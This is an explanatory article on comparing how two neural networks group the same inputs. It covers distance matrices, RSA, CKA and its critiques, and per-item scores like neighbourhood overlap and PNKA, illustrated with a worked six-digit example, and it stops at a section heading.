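# Comparing how two models group the same items

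## What it means for a model to group items together

A neural network converts each input, such as an image or a sentence, into lists of numbers on the way to an output. Inputs with similar lists lie close together in the model and form groups. To compare two models, researchers feed the same inputs to both and check whether the same ones end up close together. Two image models may group almost all inputs the same way but differ on a few hundred handwritten digits. The comparison is meant to find those digits, such as certain 3s and 5s that form one group in the first model and two in the second.

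People compare models this way mostly for practical reasons. A developer who retrains a model on more data or changes its architecture would like to know how the new model differs from the old one. Test scores and outputs give part of the answer. But *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023), a survey of the field, points out that models with different internals can produce similar outputs, so someone who looks only at outputs can miss a difference.

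Two items are grouped together in a model when the distance between them is small compared with the distances to other items. Neither model is asked to sort the items. Kriegeskorte and Kievit (2013) explain in *Representational geometry* that this closeness matters because, when items cluster in one brain region, the regions that read its activity can easily treat them as one kind and ignore their differences. Much the same applies to the later layers of a network, which read the activity of earlier ones.

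### Why the coordinates of two models do not match

An item is one input that both models receive. A layer is one of the successive steps in a network's calculation, and an item's embedding is the list of numbers a model uses to represent it at a chosen layer. Klabunde and colleagues collect the embeddings in a table with one row per item and one column per neuron. Some image networks produce a grid of numbers at each layer, which is flattened into a single row.

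Comparing two models starts with two tables over the same items, and one table can't be subtracted from the other if their widths differ. In *Representational Difference Explanations*, for example, Kondapaneni, Mac Aodha and Perona (2025) trained one small digit network with 8 output numbers and others with 64, and subtracting a row of 64 numbers from a row of 8 is meaningless.

Even if the two tables have the same width, the fifth column of one has no particular relation to the fifth column of the other, because the order of a network's neurons is arbitrary. Rotation can also change every coordinate, but it preserves the distances between items. For example, if two items are at (1, 2) and (4, 6), a quarter turn of the plane moves them to (−2, 1) and (−6, 4). All four coordinates change, but the distance between the items is √(3² + 4²) = 5 before the turn and √(4² + 3²) = 5 after it.

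Rotation leaves distances unchanged in any number of dimensions. If two embeddings are rows x and y, and the rotation is a square matrix U with UUᵀ = I, where I is the identity matrix, then the squared distance after the rotation is (x − y)UUᵀ(x − y)ᵀ. Multiplying by the identity matrix changes nothing, so this equals (x − y)(x − y)ᵀ, the squared distance before the rotation.

Training gives no reason to expect two models' activations to have the same rotation. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, note that developers commonly draw a network's initial weights from a distribution that is the same in every direction, so applying a fixed rotation to the activations would not change how likely training is to take any given course. Which rotated version a particular run produces is therefore a matter of chance. There are exceptions.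 Klabunde and colleagues mention word embeddings whose builders tie each axis to a scale such as "bright" to "dark", and rotating those embeddings destroys information.

The philosopher Paul Churchland proposed that two concepts are similar when they occupy nearby positions in a network's space of activations. Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore objected in 1992 that, on this view, nobody can compare two minds or two networks without first establishing that the dimensions of their spaces mean the same thing. Laakso and Cottrell (1998), in *How Can I Know What You Think?*, replied that two spaces represent the items alike if the distances between the items are the same in both. One can check this without knowing what any axis means or how many axes there are.

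Laakso and Cottrell tested the idea on small networks that learned to sort 627 colour samples into red, yellow, green, blue and purple. They encoded the samples as numbers in four different ways and trained five networks on each encoding, always with three hidden units. They then correlated the distances between samples in one network with the same distances in another, where a correlation of 1 would be perfect agreement. Networks with the same encoding but different random starting weights correlated above 0.87. Correlations between networks with different encodings stayed above 0.8 for three of the four encodings and were somewhat lower for the fourth, which did little more than number the samples in order.

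Three hidden units and five colours make a very small test, but larger networks have given similar results. *Relative representations enable zero-shot latent space communication* (2022) reports that separate training runs gave embeddings with different coordinates but approximately the same distances. Kornblith and colleagues also report similar Euclidean distances across networks that started from different random weights. These regularities aren't guaranteed to hold for a new pair of models, but they make it sensible to compare distances. If distances differed on every training run, we would learn very little from a disagreement between two models.

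### Distances and angles

Euclidean distance is ordinary straight-line distance. For embeddings x and y with d numbers each, it is

√((x₁ − y₁)² + (x₂ − y₂)² + … + (x_d − y_d)²).

A model's distance matrix is the table of these distances for all pairs of items. Its rows and columns list the items in the same order, so the matrix is symmetric with zeros on the diagonal. With n items, there are n(n − 1)/2 distinct pairs. The size of the matrix doesn't depend on the width of the embeddings. Models with 8 and 64 embedding columns both produce n-by-n matrices, and entry (i, j) refers to the same two items in each. The full set of pairwise distances or similarities is called the model's similarity structure.

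Cosine similarity, the common alternative, is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) describes computing it by scaling both vectors to length 1 and taking their dot product, which means multiplying them number by number and adding up the results. The result is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular vectors and −1 for opposite ones. Subtracting it from 1 gives a distance-like value that is small for similar items.

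Euclidean distance and cosine similarity can give different answers about which items are close. For example, if x = (1, 1), y = (10, 10) and z = (1, 0), then z is closer to x by Euclidean distance, at 1 compared with 12.7 for y. By cosine similarity, y is closer, because it points in the same direction as x while z is 45 degrees off. Using cosine similarity assumes that the length of an embedding carries no relevant information, which may or may not be true of the model being studied.

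Changing the whole set of embeddings can also affect distances and angles differently, and Klabunde and colleagues list the cases. Reordering the neurons, rotating the space or reflecting it preserves both. Multiplying every embedding by the same positive number preserves angles but multiplies all distances by that number. Adding the same vector to every embedding preserves distances but generally changes angles. Stretching some directions more than others generally changes both.

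### From psychology to brains to networks

Neuroscientists faced a harder version of the correspondence problem. In *Matching Categorical Object Representations in Inferior Temporal Cortex of Man and Monkey*, Kriegeskorte, Mur and colleagues (2008) investigated whether monkeys and humans represent objects alike. They showed the same 92 images to two monkeys and four people. The monkey data were firing rates of 674 single neurons in inferior temporal cortex, a region involved in recognising objects. The human data were brain-scanner signals from 316 voxels, blocks of tissue about two millimetres across. They argue that neurons cannot be matched one to one between individuals, because individuals have different numbers of neurons, and the human data in this study did not come from single neurons.

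They therefore compared each image's response pattern only with the patterns for the other images in the same species. They measured the distance between two patterns as 1 − r, where r is the correlation between them across neurons or voxels. This gave a 92-by-92 matrix for each species, which they called a "representational dissimilarity matrix". The two matrices matched closely, and pairs of images far apart in the monkey data tended to be far apart in the human data. In both, animate objects were separated from inanimate ones, and faces were especially close together.

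A methods paper from a month earlier, *Representational similarity analysis* (2008), had named the approach and set out its wider purpose, which was to test computational models against brains. Comparing distance matrices avoids the difficult question of which unit of the model corresponds to which voxel. Kriegeskorte and colleagues trace the underlying idea to Shepard and Chipman's 1970 work in mathematical psychology, and credit Edelman with first applying it to brain scans in 1998. Kornblith and colleagues later used the same two steps for pairs of neural networks, measuring the similarity of every pair of items within each network and then comparing the two structures.

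### Six digits on a line

A case small enough to check by hand helps from here on. Six images of handwritten digits, two 3s, two 5s and two 0s, go into two models, P and Q. Each model has an embedding of just one number, so the items lie on a line and the Euclidean distance between two of them is the difference of their positions. (Cosine would be useless on this line: all positive numbers point the same way, and an item at zero has no direction.)

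In model P, the positions are 3a = 0, 3b = 1, 5a = 5, 5b = 6.5, 0a = 20 and 0b = 22. Model Q has the same positions except that 3b and 5a are swapped, so 5a = 1 and 3b = 5.

Distance matrix of model P:

| | 3a | 3b | 5a | 5b | 0a | 0b | Nearest neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3a | 0 | 1 | 5 | 6.5 | 20 | 22 | 3b |
| 3b | 1 | 0 | 4 | 5.5 | 19 | 21 | 3a |
| 5a | 5 | 4 | 0 | 1.5 | 15 | 17 | 5b |
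| 5b | 6.5 | 5.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 13.5 | 15.5 | 5a |
| 0a | 20 | 19 | 15 | 13.5 | 0 | 2 | 0b |
| 0b | 22 | 21 | 17 | 15.5 | 2 | 0 | 0a |

Distance matrix of model Q:

| | 3a | 3b | 5a | 5b | 0a | 0b | Nearest neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3a | 0 | 5 | 1 | 6.5 | 20 | 22 | 5a |
| 3b | 5 | 0 | 4 | 1.5 | 15 | 17 | 5b |
| 5a | 1 | 4 | 0 | 5.5 | 19 | 21 | 3a |
| 5b | 6.5 | 1.5 | 5.5 | 0 | 13.5 | 15.5 | 3b |
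| 0a | 20 | 15 | 19 | 13.5 | 0 | 2 | 0b |
| 0b | 22 | 17 | 21 | 15.5 | 2 | 0 | 0a |

In P, every digit's nearest neighbour is the other digit of its class. In Q, the 0s are still each other's nearest neighbours, but each 3 is nearest to a 5 and each 5 is nearest to a 3. Q therefore shows class mixing, where items with different labels lie so close together that their neighbourhoods contain both labels. People supplied the labels, and neither matrix contains them.

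With two items per class, at least one of an item's two nearest neighbours must carry a different label, so counting two neighbours would show mixing everywhere, even in P. Only the single nearest neighbour is informative here. Real data sets have more items per class, so more neighbours can be counted. Kondapaneni and colleagues compared two stages of a network trained on the digits 3, 5 and 8, an early one with 94% accuracy and the final one with 98%. They found that certain styles of the three digits lay close together in the early stage but not in the final one.

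Eight of the fifteen distances differ between P and Q, each by exactly 4. The distance between 3a and 3b goes from 1 to 5, which breaks up a class. The distance between 3b and 0b goes from 21 to 17, which hardly matters because they are far apart either way. Plain subtraction gives both changes the same weight.

Neighbour rank is one remedy. The rank of item j from item i is its place when all the other items are sorted by distance from i, with 1 the nearest. From 3b, item 3a has rank 1 in P and rank 3 in Q, while 0b has rank 5 in both. Ranks also remove differences in scale. Multiplying all of Q's positions by ten would multiply its distances by ten but leave its ranks unchanged, which is why Kondapaneni and colleagues use ranks to make two models comparable.

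Ranks don't preserve the size of the distances. In P, item 5b has rank 2 among the neighbours of 0a at a distance of 13.5, and 5a has rank 2 among the neighbours of 3b at a distance of only 4. Ranks are also not always symmetric. Although 5b is the second-nearest neighbour of 0a, 0a is only the fourth-nearest neighbour of 5b.

The task is to recover the mixing from the two matrices alone, without labels, positions or images. A successful method would find two tight pairs that exist only in P (3a with 3b, and 5a with 5b) and two that exist only in Q (3a with 5a, and 3b with 5b). Each of these pairs is a one-model group, a set of items that lie close together in one model and apart in the other. With six items, a reader can find these groups by eye, but Kondapaneni and colleagues worked with up to 5,000 items, which makes about 12.5 million pairs.

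### What to have ready before starting

Comparing two models requires the same items in the same order for both. For example, the lists of fifteen distances for P and Q contain the same numbers, so a summary that ignores which item is which, such as the average distance, is the same for both models. The choice of items also affects what a comparison can find.

Each layer of a model has its own distance matrix, so comparing two models requires choosing a layer from each. *Comparison of deep neural networks to spatio-temporal cortical dynamics*, for instance, computed one 118-by-118 matrix for each layer of an image network before comparing the layers with brain recordings. A result therefore describes two layers, and another pair from the same two models may give a different result. The comparison also requires access to the embeddings, which a service that returns only finished answers does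 not provide.

The last choice is the distance measure, which should be the same for both models. Otherwise, a difference between two measures, as with (1, 1), (10, 10) and (1, 0) above, could be mistaken for a disagreement between the models. *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* (Nili, Wingfield and colleagues, 2014) introduced a Matlab toolbox for these calculations, and the Kriegeskorte Lab lists a Python toolbox among its 2025 publications.

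## Measuring overall agreement, and what one score leaves out

Most comparisons of two models report a single number for how closely their similarity structures agree. Three common measures are the correlation between the two distance matrices, centered kernel alignment (CKA) and the mean overlap of neighbourhoods. For the six digits, these are about 0.92, 0.93 and 0.33. P and Q look nearly the same by correlation and CKA, but the overlap is low because only two of the six digits have the same nearest neighbour in both models.

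### Correlation between the distance matrices

As a score, representational similarity analysis (RSA) takes the n(n − 1)/2 distances from each model, lists them in the same order of pairs and correlates the two lists. If p and q are the distances of a pair in the two models, and p̄ and q̄ are the averages over all pairs, the Pearson correlation is

r = Σ(p − p̄)(q − q̄) / √(Σ(p − p̄)² × Σ(q − q̄)²).

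This is easy to work out for P and Q because their lists contain the same fifteen numbers in a different order. Both lists have an average of 11.23 and a sum of squared deviations of 850.4, so the formula reduces to r = 1 − Σ(p − q)² / (2 × 850.4). Eight distances differ by 4, so Σ(p − q)² = 8 × 16 = 128 and r = 1 − 128/1,701 ≈ 0.92.

Multiplying all of one model's distances by the same positive number, or adding the same number to all of them, leaves r unchanged. The founders of RSA correlated ranks instead, as Klabunde and colleagues note in their survey. This method replaces each distance with its rank among all the distances in the matrix, so any change that preserves their order leaves the result the same. For P and Q, the rank correlation is 0.82.

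When comparing two networks, the founders' distance, 1 minus the correlation across neurons, can change if one network's activations are rotated. This is because the correlation subtracts each item's average over its neurons, and a rotation can change that average. Rotation doesn't change Euclidean distance.

### Linear CKA

CKA starts from dot products instead of distances. Let X and Y be the two tables of embeddings, with each column shifted so that its average is zero. The table XXᵀ then holds the dot product of every pair of items in the first model, and YYᵀ does the same for the second. Linear CKA is the cosine of the angle between these two tables, each read as one long vector. Kornblith and colleagues give an equivalent formula that avoids the n-by-n tables:

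CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖·‖ means squaring every entry of a table, adding up the squares and taking the root. The result lies between 0 and 1. Rotating, reflecting, shifting or uniformly enlarging either set of embeddings doesn't affect it.

With one number per item, CKA is the square of the correlation between the two lists of positions. For P and Q that correlation is 0.965, so CKA is 0.93. This is close to the RSA score because the two measures are related. In *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems*, Wu, Saha and colleagues (2025) cite recent theoretical work in which RSA and linear CKA are equivalent when both are appropriately centred.

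With more than one column, CKA gives most weight to the directions in which the embeddings vary most. Kornblith and colleagues show this by splitting each model into its principal directions. If uᵢ and vⱼ are the patterns of the items along those directions, and λᵢ and μⱼ measure how much variation each one carries, then

CKA = Σᵢⱼ λᵢμⱼ(uᵢ · vⱼ)² / (√Σλᵢ² × √Σμⱼ²).

A direction with a tenth of the variation in both models gets a hundredth of the weight. If two classes differ only along such a direction, one model can merge them with little effect on the score.

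Two results support weighting directions by how much they vary. Canonical correlation analysis, an older method, finds the combinations of neurons that correlate best between two models, without accounting for how much each combination varies. Kornblith and colleagues prove that a score that stays the same under every invertible linear change of the embeddings can't distinguish between full-rank representations that are at least as wide as the number of items. They also trained ten image networks with the same architecture from different random weights, then tested whether each layer of one network was most similar to the layer in the same position in another. Linear CKA found the right layer 99.3% of the time, linear regression 45.4%, and the variants of canonical correlation analysis between 1.4% and 15.1%.

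### Mean neighbourhood overlap

The third score uses only each item's nearest neighbours. If N_P(i) and N_Q(i) are the k nearest neighbours of item i in the two models, the mean overlap is

(1/n) Σᵢ |N_P(i) ∩ N_Q(i)| / k,

where the vertical bars count the items that both sets share. A common variant, the Jaccard similarity, divides by the number of items that appear in either set instead of by k. With k = 1 the two versions agree. In the example only the two 0s keep theirs, so the score is 2/6 = 0.33.

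Neither version measures how far away the neighbours are, their order within the k, or anything beyond the k-th. The score therefore depends heavily on k. With k = 2, the overlap between P and Q jumps to 0.83. For instance, the two nearest neighbours of 3a are 3b and 5a in both models, but in a different order. With k = 5, every digit has all the others as neighbours, so any two models score 1. Klabunde and colleagues describe a stricter variant that multiplies the Jaccard similarity by a measure of how well the order of the shared neighbours agrees.

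### Why 0.92 and 0.33 can both be right

Eight of the fifteen distances are between a 0 and a 3 or a 5. In both models, these eight are all at least 13.5 and the other seven are at most 6.5. This split between long and short distances accounts for 89% of the variation (756.2 of 850.4). The split is the same in P and Q, so the correlation would be 0.89 even if the two models' distances were unrelated among the long distances and among the short ones.

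The mixing of 3s and 5s appears in the short distances. Among the six pairs that contain no 0, the correlation between P and Q is −0.30. This doesn't show in the overall score because a correlation weights each pair by how far its distance is from the average, and most of that deviation comes from the long distances.

With ten equally large classes, about 90% of all pairs join items of different classes. For a fixed number of neighbours per item, neighbouring pairs make up a smaller share of all pairs as the data set grows. With 5,000 items and ten neighbours each, at most 50,000 of the 12.5 million pairs are neighbours, or 0.4%. Many of a model's neighbourhoods could therefore change with little effect on the correlation.

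One remedy is to replace the dot product in CKA with a similarity that decreases with distance. The usual choice is the radial basis function (RBF) kernel, exp(−d²/2σ²), where d is the distance between two items and the bandwidth σ sets how quickly similarity decreases. Kornblith and colleagues set σ to a fraction of the median distance. In the example, the median distance is 13.5. With σ set to 0.2 of that, or 2.7, switching to the RBF kernel lowers CKA between P and Q from 0.93 to 0.65.

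At this bandwidth, however, Kornblith and colleagues matched only 80.6% of layers correctly, compared with 99.1% at twice the bandwidth. A local score also needs more data. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) reports that most versions of CKA stabilized with 10,000 images, while the RBF version with a bandwidth of 0.2 needed 30,000 and depended more on which images were in the set.

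Some scores that look at neighbours also miss the mixing. CKNNA, another variant of CKA, adds up only the pairs of items that are among each other's k nearest neighbours in both models. *RL's Razor* (2025) gives the formula with the same pairs in the numerator and denominator. With k = 1, the two 0s are the only such pair among the six digits. The sum therefore leaves out every digit on which P and Q disagree, and CKNNA is exactly 1. If the denominator uses each model's own neighbouring pairs instead, the score is 0.78.

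### Testing the scores against known answers

Deciding which score to trust requires models whose true similarity is known in advance. *ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark of such cases, covering 24 measures, 14 network architectures and seven data sets of graphs, text and images. There is no general standard for how similar two models are, so the benchmark sets one in two ways.

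In one approach, which the researchers call grounding by prediction, they train ten models per data set that differ only in their random seed. They expect models whose outputs differ more to have less similar embeddings. One test measures how much the models differ in accuracy, and another measures how much their individual outputs differ.

Grounding by design means training groups of models in ways that should produce different embeddings, then checking whether a measure gives higher similarity scores to models from the same group than to models from different groups. In one test, the groups differ in how many of the training labels are random. In another, the training data contain an artificial clue to the label, which is more reliable for some groups than for others. A third test varies the amount of augmentation, which adds altered copies of the training data. The last test in the benchmark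 compares layers within one network, where layers close together should be more similar than layers far apart.

No measure won throughout. Averaged over all the tests, linear CKA ranked first for language, eighth for images and eleventh for graphs. Jaccard overlap did best for images, and neighbourhood measures in general did well for graphs. RSA didn't stand out in any of the three. These are the results for one image network, ResNet18, on 100 classes of the ImageNet photo collection:

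| Test | RSA | Linear CKA | Jaccard overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in accuracy | 0.06 | 0.36 | −0.11 |
| Difference in outputs | 0.12 | 0.30 | 0.36 |
| Random labels | 0.75 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Artificial clue | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Augmentation | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.79 |
| Order of layers | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.55 |

The first two rows and the last are rank correlations with the expected answer. The other three show how well a measure separates the groups, where 1 is perfect separation. All three scores detect large differences in training, such as reliance on the artificial clue. They are much worse at detecting the subtler differences in output between models that differ only in their seed, where none gets above 0.36.

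The "known" answers also rest on assumptions. Klabunde and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully control what a model learns, and that two models that behave identically may still work differently inside. Except in the layer test, the paper's results apply only to the final hidden layer.

### The case against CKA

CKA has drawn the most criticism, partly because so many researchers use it. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, proved that it can collapse when one part of the data moves as a block. Take a centred set of embeddings and a subset S that contains a share ρ of the items, at most half. Make a copy in which S lies further and further from the rest. The linear CKA between the original and the copy approaches

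ρ/(1 − ρ) × ‖average of S‖² / (average of ‖x‖²) × √D,

where D estimates how many directions the embeddings effectively use.

The six digits show how severe this can be. Suppose a copy of P has both 5s moved 1,000 to the right. Every digit keeps the same nearest neighbour, so the overlap is 1. In the formula, ρ is 1/3, the 5s average −3.33 after centring, the average squared position is 76.2, and D is 1 on a line. The limit is therefore 0.5 × 11.1/76.2, or about 0.07, and CKA is already 0.06 at a shift of 1,000.

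A single extreme outlier can have the same effect. Its share ρ is 1/n, which is tiny in a data set of tens of thousands, so it can bring the score close to zero. Davari and colleagues point out that the next layer of a network can easily ignore such a shift, leaving the outputs unchanged. They also developed an optimisation procedure that raises or lowers CKA without substantially changing what the network does.

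CKA can also err in the other direction. Davari and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which Ding and colleagues removed the low-variance directions from a model's embeddings. Classifiers trained on what was left were significantly less accurate, but CKA was insensitive to the loss. In 2022, Nguyen and colleagues traced the high CKA between the later layers of large networks to a few dominant data points. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) shows mathematically that strong noise, spread over many neurons and irrelevant to the task, can push CKA towards zero for representations that are otherwise identical.

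One response is to correct the bias in the CKA estimate, which is the subject of *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024). Klabunde and colleagues say in their survey that debiasing matters especially when there are fewer items than neurons. Another response is to standardise the embeddings first. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) shows that unequal scaling and duplicated features affect both raw RSA and raw CKA, and proposes a canonical CKA that removes these differences. Switching to the RBF kernel may not solve the problem, since Davari and colleagues found signs of many of the same problems there.

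None of these corrections fully answers the objection about moving blocks, and perhaps none should. Moving the 5s by 1,000 changes the geometry, so a score for overall geometry ought to fall. But CKA should not be read as a score for grouping. It is 0.93 for P and Q, although their 3s and 5s have mixed, and 0.06 for P and its stretched copy, although no neighbours have changed.

### Which scores track behaviour

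Models with different internals can produce similar outputs, so a low score doesn't necessarily mean that two models behave differently. But if their outputs differ, Klabunde and colleagues explain in their survey, their representations must differ at some layer, unless the final classification layer alone accounts for the difference. We therefore shouldn't expect similarity in representations to correlate closely with similarity in outputs in general.

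ReSi gives the most direct evidence on which score best measures overall agreement. When differences in output matter most, its results favour Jaccard overlap for images, RSA for graphs and distance correlation for language. Distance correlation is a relative of CKA that uses centred Euclidean distances.

Other recent work suggests a real but loose connection. *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction* (2026) compared models by CKA on a shared set of prompts and found consistent trends between their similarity and how they behaved when interacting. The trends held across four versions of CKA and two ways of combining the layers. Lin, Herbst and Jegelka (2026), in *Learning to Compare Neural Representations from Parameterized Computation Graphs*, trained a network to predict similarity scores from other networks' weights. Its predictions also helped to choose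 where to stitch two models together, which means feeding the output of one model's early layers into another's later layers through a small adapter. The network was not trained on any stitching results, so the scores must carry some information about whether the parts work together.

Wu and colleagues tested whether scores can distinguish families of models. For 35 image models trained on the same data, they measured the gap between the average similarity within a family and across families, in units of the typical spread. The gap was 3.95 for RSA and 3.91 for linear CKA. Freely fitted linear mappings from one model to another separated the families less well. This is good evidence that RSA and CKA pick up architecture and training method, but it provides little evidence about behaviour. *Measuring the Measures* (2025), a similar study, acknowledges that models from different families sometimes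 converge, and advises researchers to choose a score based on what they need it to distinguish.

### When one number is enough

A single score is the right tool when the question is how similar models or layers are. Someone who wants to know which of fifty models are most like a reference model needs a ranking, and comparing fifty distance matrices by eye would be impractical. Matching layers calls for a score for the same reasons. Kornblith and colleagues also used CKA to diagnose a network they had made eight times deeper. More than half of its layers were very similar to the last one, and classifiers trained on successive layers stopped improving less than halfway through the network.

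A single score is also useful for following a model through training, and *How Do the Architecture and Optimizer Affect Representation Learning?* (2024) uses linear CKA this way. The items and the measure stay the same, so a sudden drop in the score between two checkpoints shows when to look more closely. *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?* (2020) introduced a way to compute CKA from averages over small batches, so memory needn't be an obstacle.

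A single score doesn't show which items the models treat differently, which *Representational Similarity via Interpretable Visual Concepts* (2025) calls the primary limitation of most existing methods. Averaging is part of the cause, since even the neighbourhood overlap is calculated for each item before it is averaged. In the six-digit example, two models that differ from P in different ways can get the same score. Let R be a third model, identical to P except that both 5s lie 4 further to the right, at 9 and 10.5. Every digit keeps its nearest neighbour, and no classes mix. The correlation between the distances of P and R is 0.92, the same as between P and Q.

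## Finding the single items whose neighbours change

The correlation with P doesn't distinguish Q from R, but scoring each digit separately does, because only Q gives any digit a new nearest neighbour. On a real data set, a researcher can sort thousands of items by these scores and look first at the ones whose neighbours differ most.

### Overlap for one item

The mean neighbourhood overlap already contains these scores, since it is an average over items. For a single item i, the overlap is

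|N_P(i) ∩ N_Q(i)| / k.

With k = 2, the nearest neighbours of 3b are 3a and 5a in P, and 5b and 5a in Q. One of the two, 5a, is the same in both models, so the overlap is 0.5.

Boggust, Carter and Satyanarayan (2019), in *Embedding Comparator*, built an interactive tool for comparing embeddings around the Jaccard form of this score:

|N_P(i) ∩ N_Q(i)| / |N_P(i) ∪ N_Q(i)|.

For 3b, three digits appear in at least one of the two sets and one appears in both, so the Jaccard score is 1/3. If o is the plain overlap, the Jaccard score is o/(2 − o). The two scores rise together, so they rank the items in the same order. But a cut-off for one can't be used unchanged for the other, because a Jaccard score of 0.5 corresponds to a plain overlap of 0.67.

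### How the number of neighbours changes the verdict

Both forms require a choice of k, and in the six-digit example that choice decides which digits look different. These are the plain overlaps between P and Q:

| Digit | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | k = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3a | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3b | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 5a | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 5b | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0a | 1 | 1 | 0.67 | 1 |
| 0b | 1 | 1 | 0.67 | 1 |
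| Mean | 0.33 | 0.83 | 0.89 | 1 |

With k = 1, all four 3s and 5s score 0, and these are indeed the digits involved in the mixing. With k = 2, only 3b and 5a score below 1, because 3a and 5b keep the same two nearest neighbours in a different order.

With k = 3, the result is misleading. In both models, the three nearest neighbours of any 3 or 5 are the other 3s and 5s, so all four score 1. Only the 0s score lower, because the third-nearest neighbour of each is 5a in P and 3b in Q. Someone who looked only at k = 3 would inspect the 0s, which both models group in the same way.

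In a group of m items, a k larger than m − 1 causes problems because each item has only m − 1 companions, so its other neighbours have to come from outside the group. The groups here are pairs, so k = 1 fits. On real data, a very small k also causes problems, since with k = 1 the score can only be 0 or 1 and a tiny shift in distance can flip it. Group sizes are usually unknown, so it makes sense to try several values of k and see which items keep low scores.

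Some overlap also occurs by chance. Two random sets of k neighbours, drawn from n − 1 candidates, have an average overlap of k/(n − 1). For six digits that is 0.2 at k = 1 but 0.6 at k = 3, so a score of 0.67 at k = 3 is only slightly above chance. For 10,000 items and k = 50, the chance overlap is only 0.005.

The Embedding Comparator starts with k = 50, which Boggust and colleagues chose because it gave useful results across their examples, and users can change it with a slider. In a comparison of word embeddings from books of the 1900s and the 1990s, the word "les" had high overlap at small k because the same few French words surrounded it in both models. At larger k, the names of days and months showed high overlap because their wider neighbourhoods had also stayed the same.

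Users can also test an explanation with the slider. One person who tried the tool noticed that the neighbours of "content" related to being satisfied in one model and to substances in the other. Perhaps both models had learned both meanings, and k was too small to show it. The person increased k, but the neighbourhoods remained very different, which counts against that explanation.

### Letting the scores choose the items

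Before designing the tool, Boggust and colleagues interviewed 13 people who work with embeddings. Eleven of them compared models by picking items and reading their nearest neighbours, and many were uneasy about how they picked. Some relied on their knowledge of the subject and others chose items at random. Either way, they could easily miss a change they had no reason to expect.

The Embedding Comparator scores every item and puts the lowest and highest scores first. For each item, it also lists the neighbours that both models share and the neighbours that only one of them has.

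In one case study, a researcher took general-purpose English word embeddings and trained them further on film reviews, as part of a network that predicted whether a review was positive or negative. "Bore" was among the words that changed most. Its neighbours were words like "carrying" and "containing" before the extra training, and words like "boring" and "dull" afterwards. "Redeeming" moved towards negative words, probably because reviewers write that a film has "no redeeming qualities". The number 7 moved closer to positive adjectives, since reviewers give marks out of ten.

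Those changes are easy to explain afterwards. More surprisingly, "generous" had also become more negative. The researcher found reviewers in the training data who called themselves generous for giving a film two stars. Without the score, probably no one would have thought to look up that word.

A second case study used the embeddings trained on books from different decades. Between the 1900s and the 1990s, the low-scoring words included "gay", which moved from "happy" to "homosexual", and "major", which moved from a military meaning towards "important". Linguists had already documented both changes, so these words help check the score. "Aids" also changed, from a word for assistance to the name of a disease. Earlier work had found such words by first aligning the embeddings of different decades, but comparing neighbour lists doesn't require this step.

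Boggust and colleagues then asked 15 people to compare two of these historical models, once with the tool and once in a programming notebook with starter code. On average, participants reached their first insight after 1 minute 16 seconds with the tool and 8 minutes 13 seconds in the notebook, and they had 10.7 insights with the tool and 4.1 in the notebook. An insight was any remark that a word or type of word was represented similarly or differently in a meaningful way, so the study doesn't show how many of the insights were correct. The tool also supplied plots and neighbour lists, so the scores alone may not account for the whole gain.

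### Comparing the whole similarity profile

Kolling, Speicher and colleagues (2023) proposed pointwise normalized kernel alignment (PNKA) in *Pointwise Representational Similarity*. This score needs no k because it uses an item's similarity to every other item.

It starts from the same two tables of dot products as linear CKA, XXᵀ and YYᵀ. If aᵢ and bᵢ are the rows for item i in these tables, then

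PNKA(i) = (aᵢ · bᵢ) / (‖aᵢ‖ × ‖bᵢ‖).

PNKA scores each item by the cosine of the angle between its rows in the two models' similarity tables, whereas CKA compares the whole tables at once. Rotating either set of embeddings or scaling it uniformly doesn't change the PNKA score. Kolling and colleagues report that the average PNKA score over all items behaves much like CKA.

PNKA works poorly on the six digits because each embedding is a single number. The row for item i is then just the item's own position multiplied by the list of all positions. The cosine cancels that multiplier, apart from its sign, so every digit gets the same PNKA of 0.965, including the 0s. Embeddings with more columns have this problem to a lesser degree, because their rows aren't all multiples of one list.

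Replacing the dot product with the RBF kernel fixes the problem in this example. With the bandwidth of 2.7 used earlier and no centring, PNKA is 0.70 for 3a, 0.72 for 3b and 5a, 0.69 for 5b, and 1 for both 0s. Kolling and colleagues mention this kernel as an option but use only dot products in their experiments.

Linear PNKA, like CKA, is sensitive to blocks that move together. In the copy of P with both 5s shifted by 1,000, PNKA is −0.25 for the 3s and 0.25 for the other four digits. PNKA can therefore be low even when an item's neighbours haven't changed, so a low value is only a reason to check them.

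On real images, the two kinds of score tend to agree. Kolling and colleagues trained pairs of networks on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photos in ten classes. The networks in a pair differed only in their random starting weights. Across the 10,000 test images, those with a higher PNKA also had more of the same nearest neighbours in both networks.

Such a pair has high overall similarity, with a CKA above 0.9, but an average of 710 of the 10,000 images had a PNKA below 0.85. These tended to be the images to which the two networks gave different labels, and most of them were misclassified. Some errors are inevitable when the networks disagree, since they can't both be right. But PNKA is calculated without labels or outputs, and it still identified images that the networks had trouble classifying. When the researchers distorted 10% of the test images, the distorted ones scored lower than the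 rest, so a low score may also indicate unusual input.

The same score can measure a single neuron's contribution by comparing a layer with and without it. For each class, Kolling and colleagues selected the 50 neurons whose removal most affected images of that class. They then trained a linear probe, a linear classifier on frozen embeddings, using only those neurons. Its accuracy on that class was at least 98% for all ten classes, compared with 82% to 96% for 50 neurons chosen at random.

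### What PNKA showed about fairness interventions

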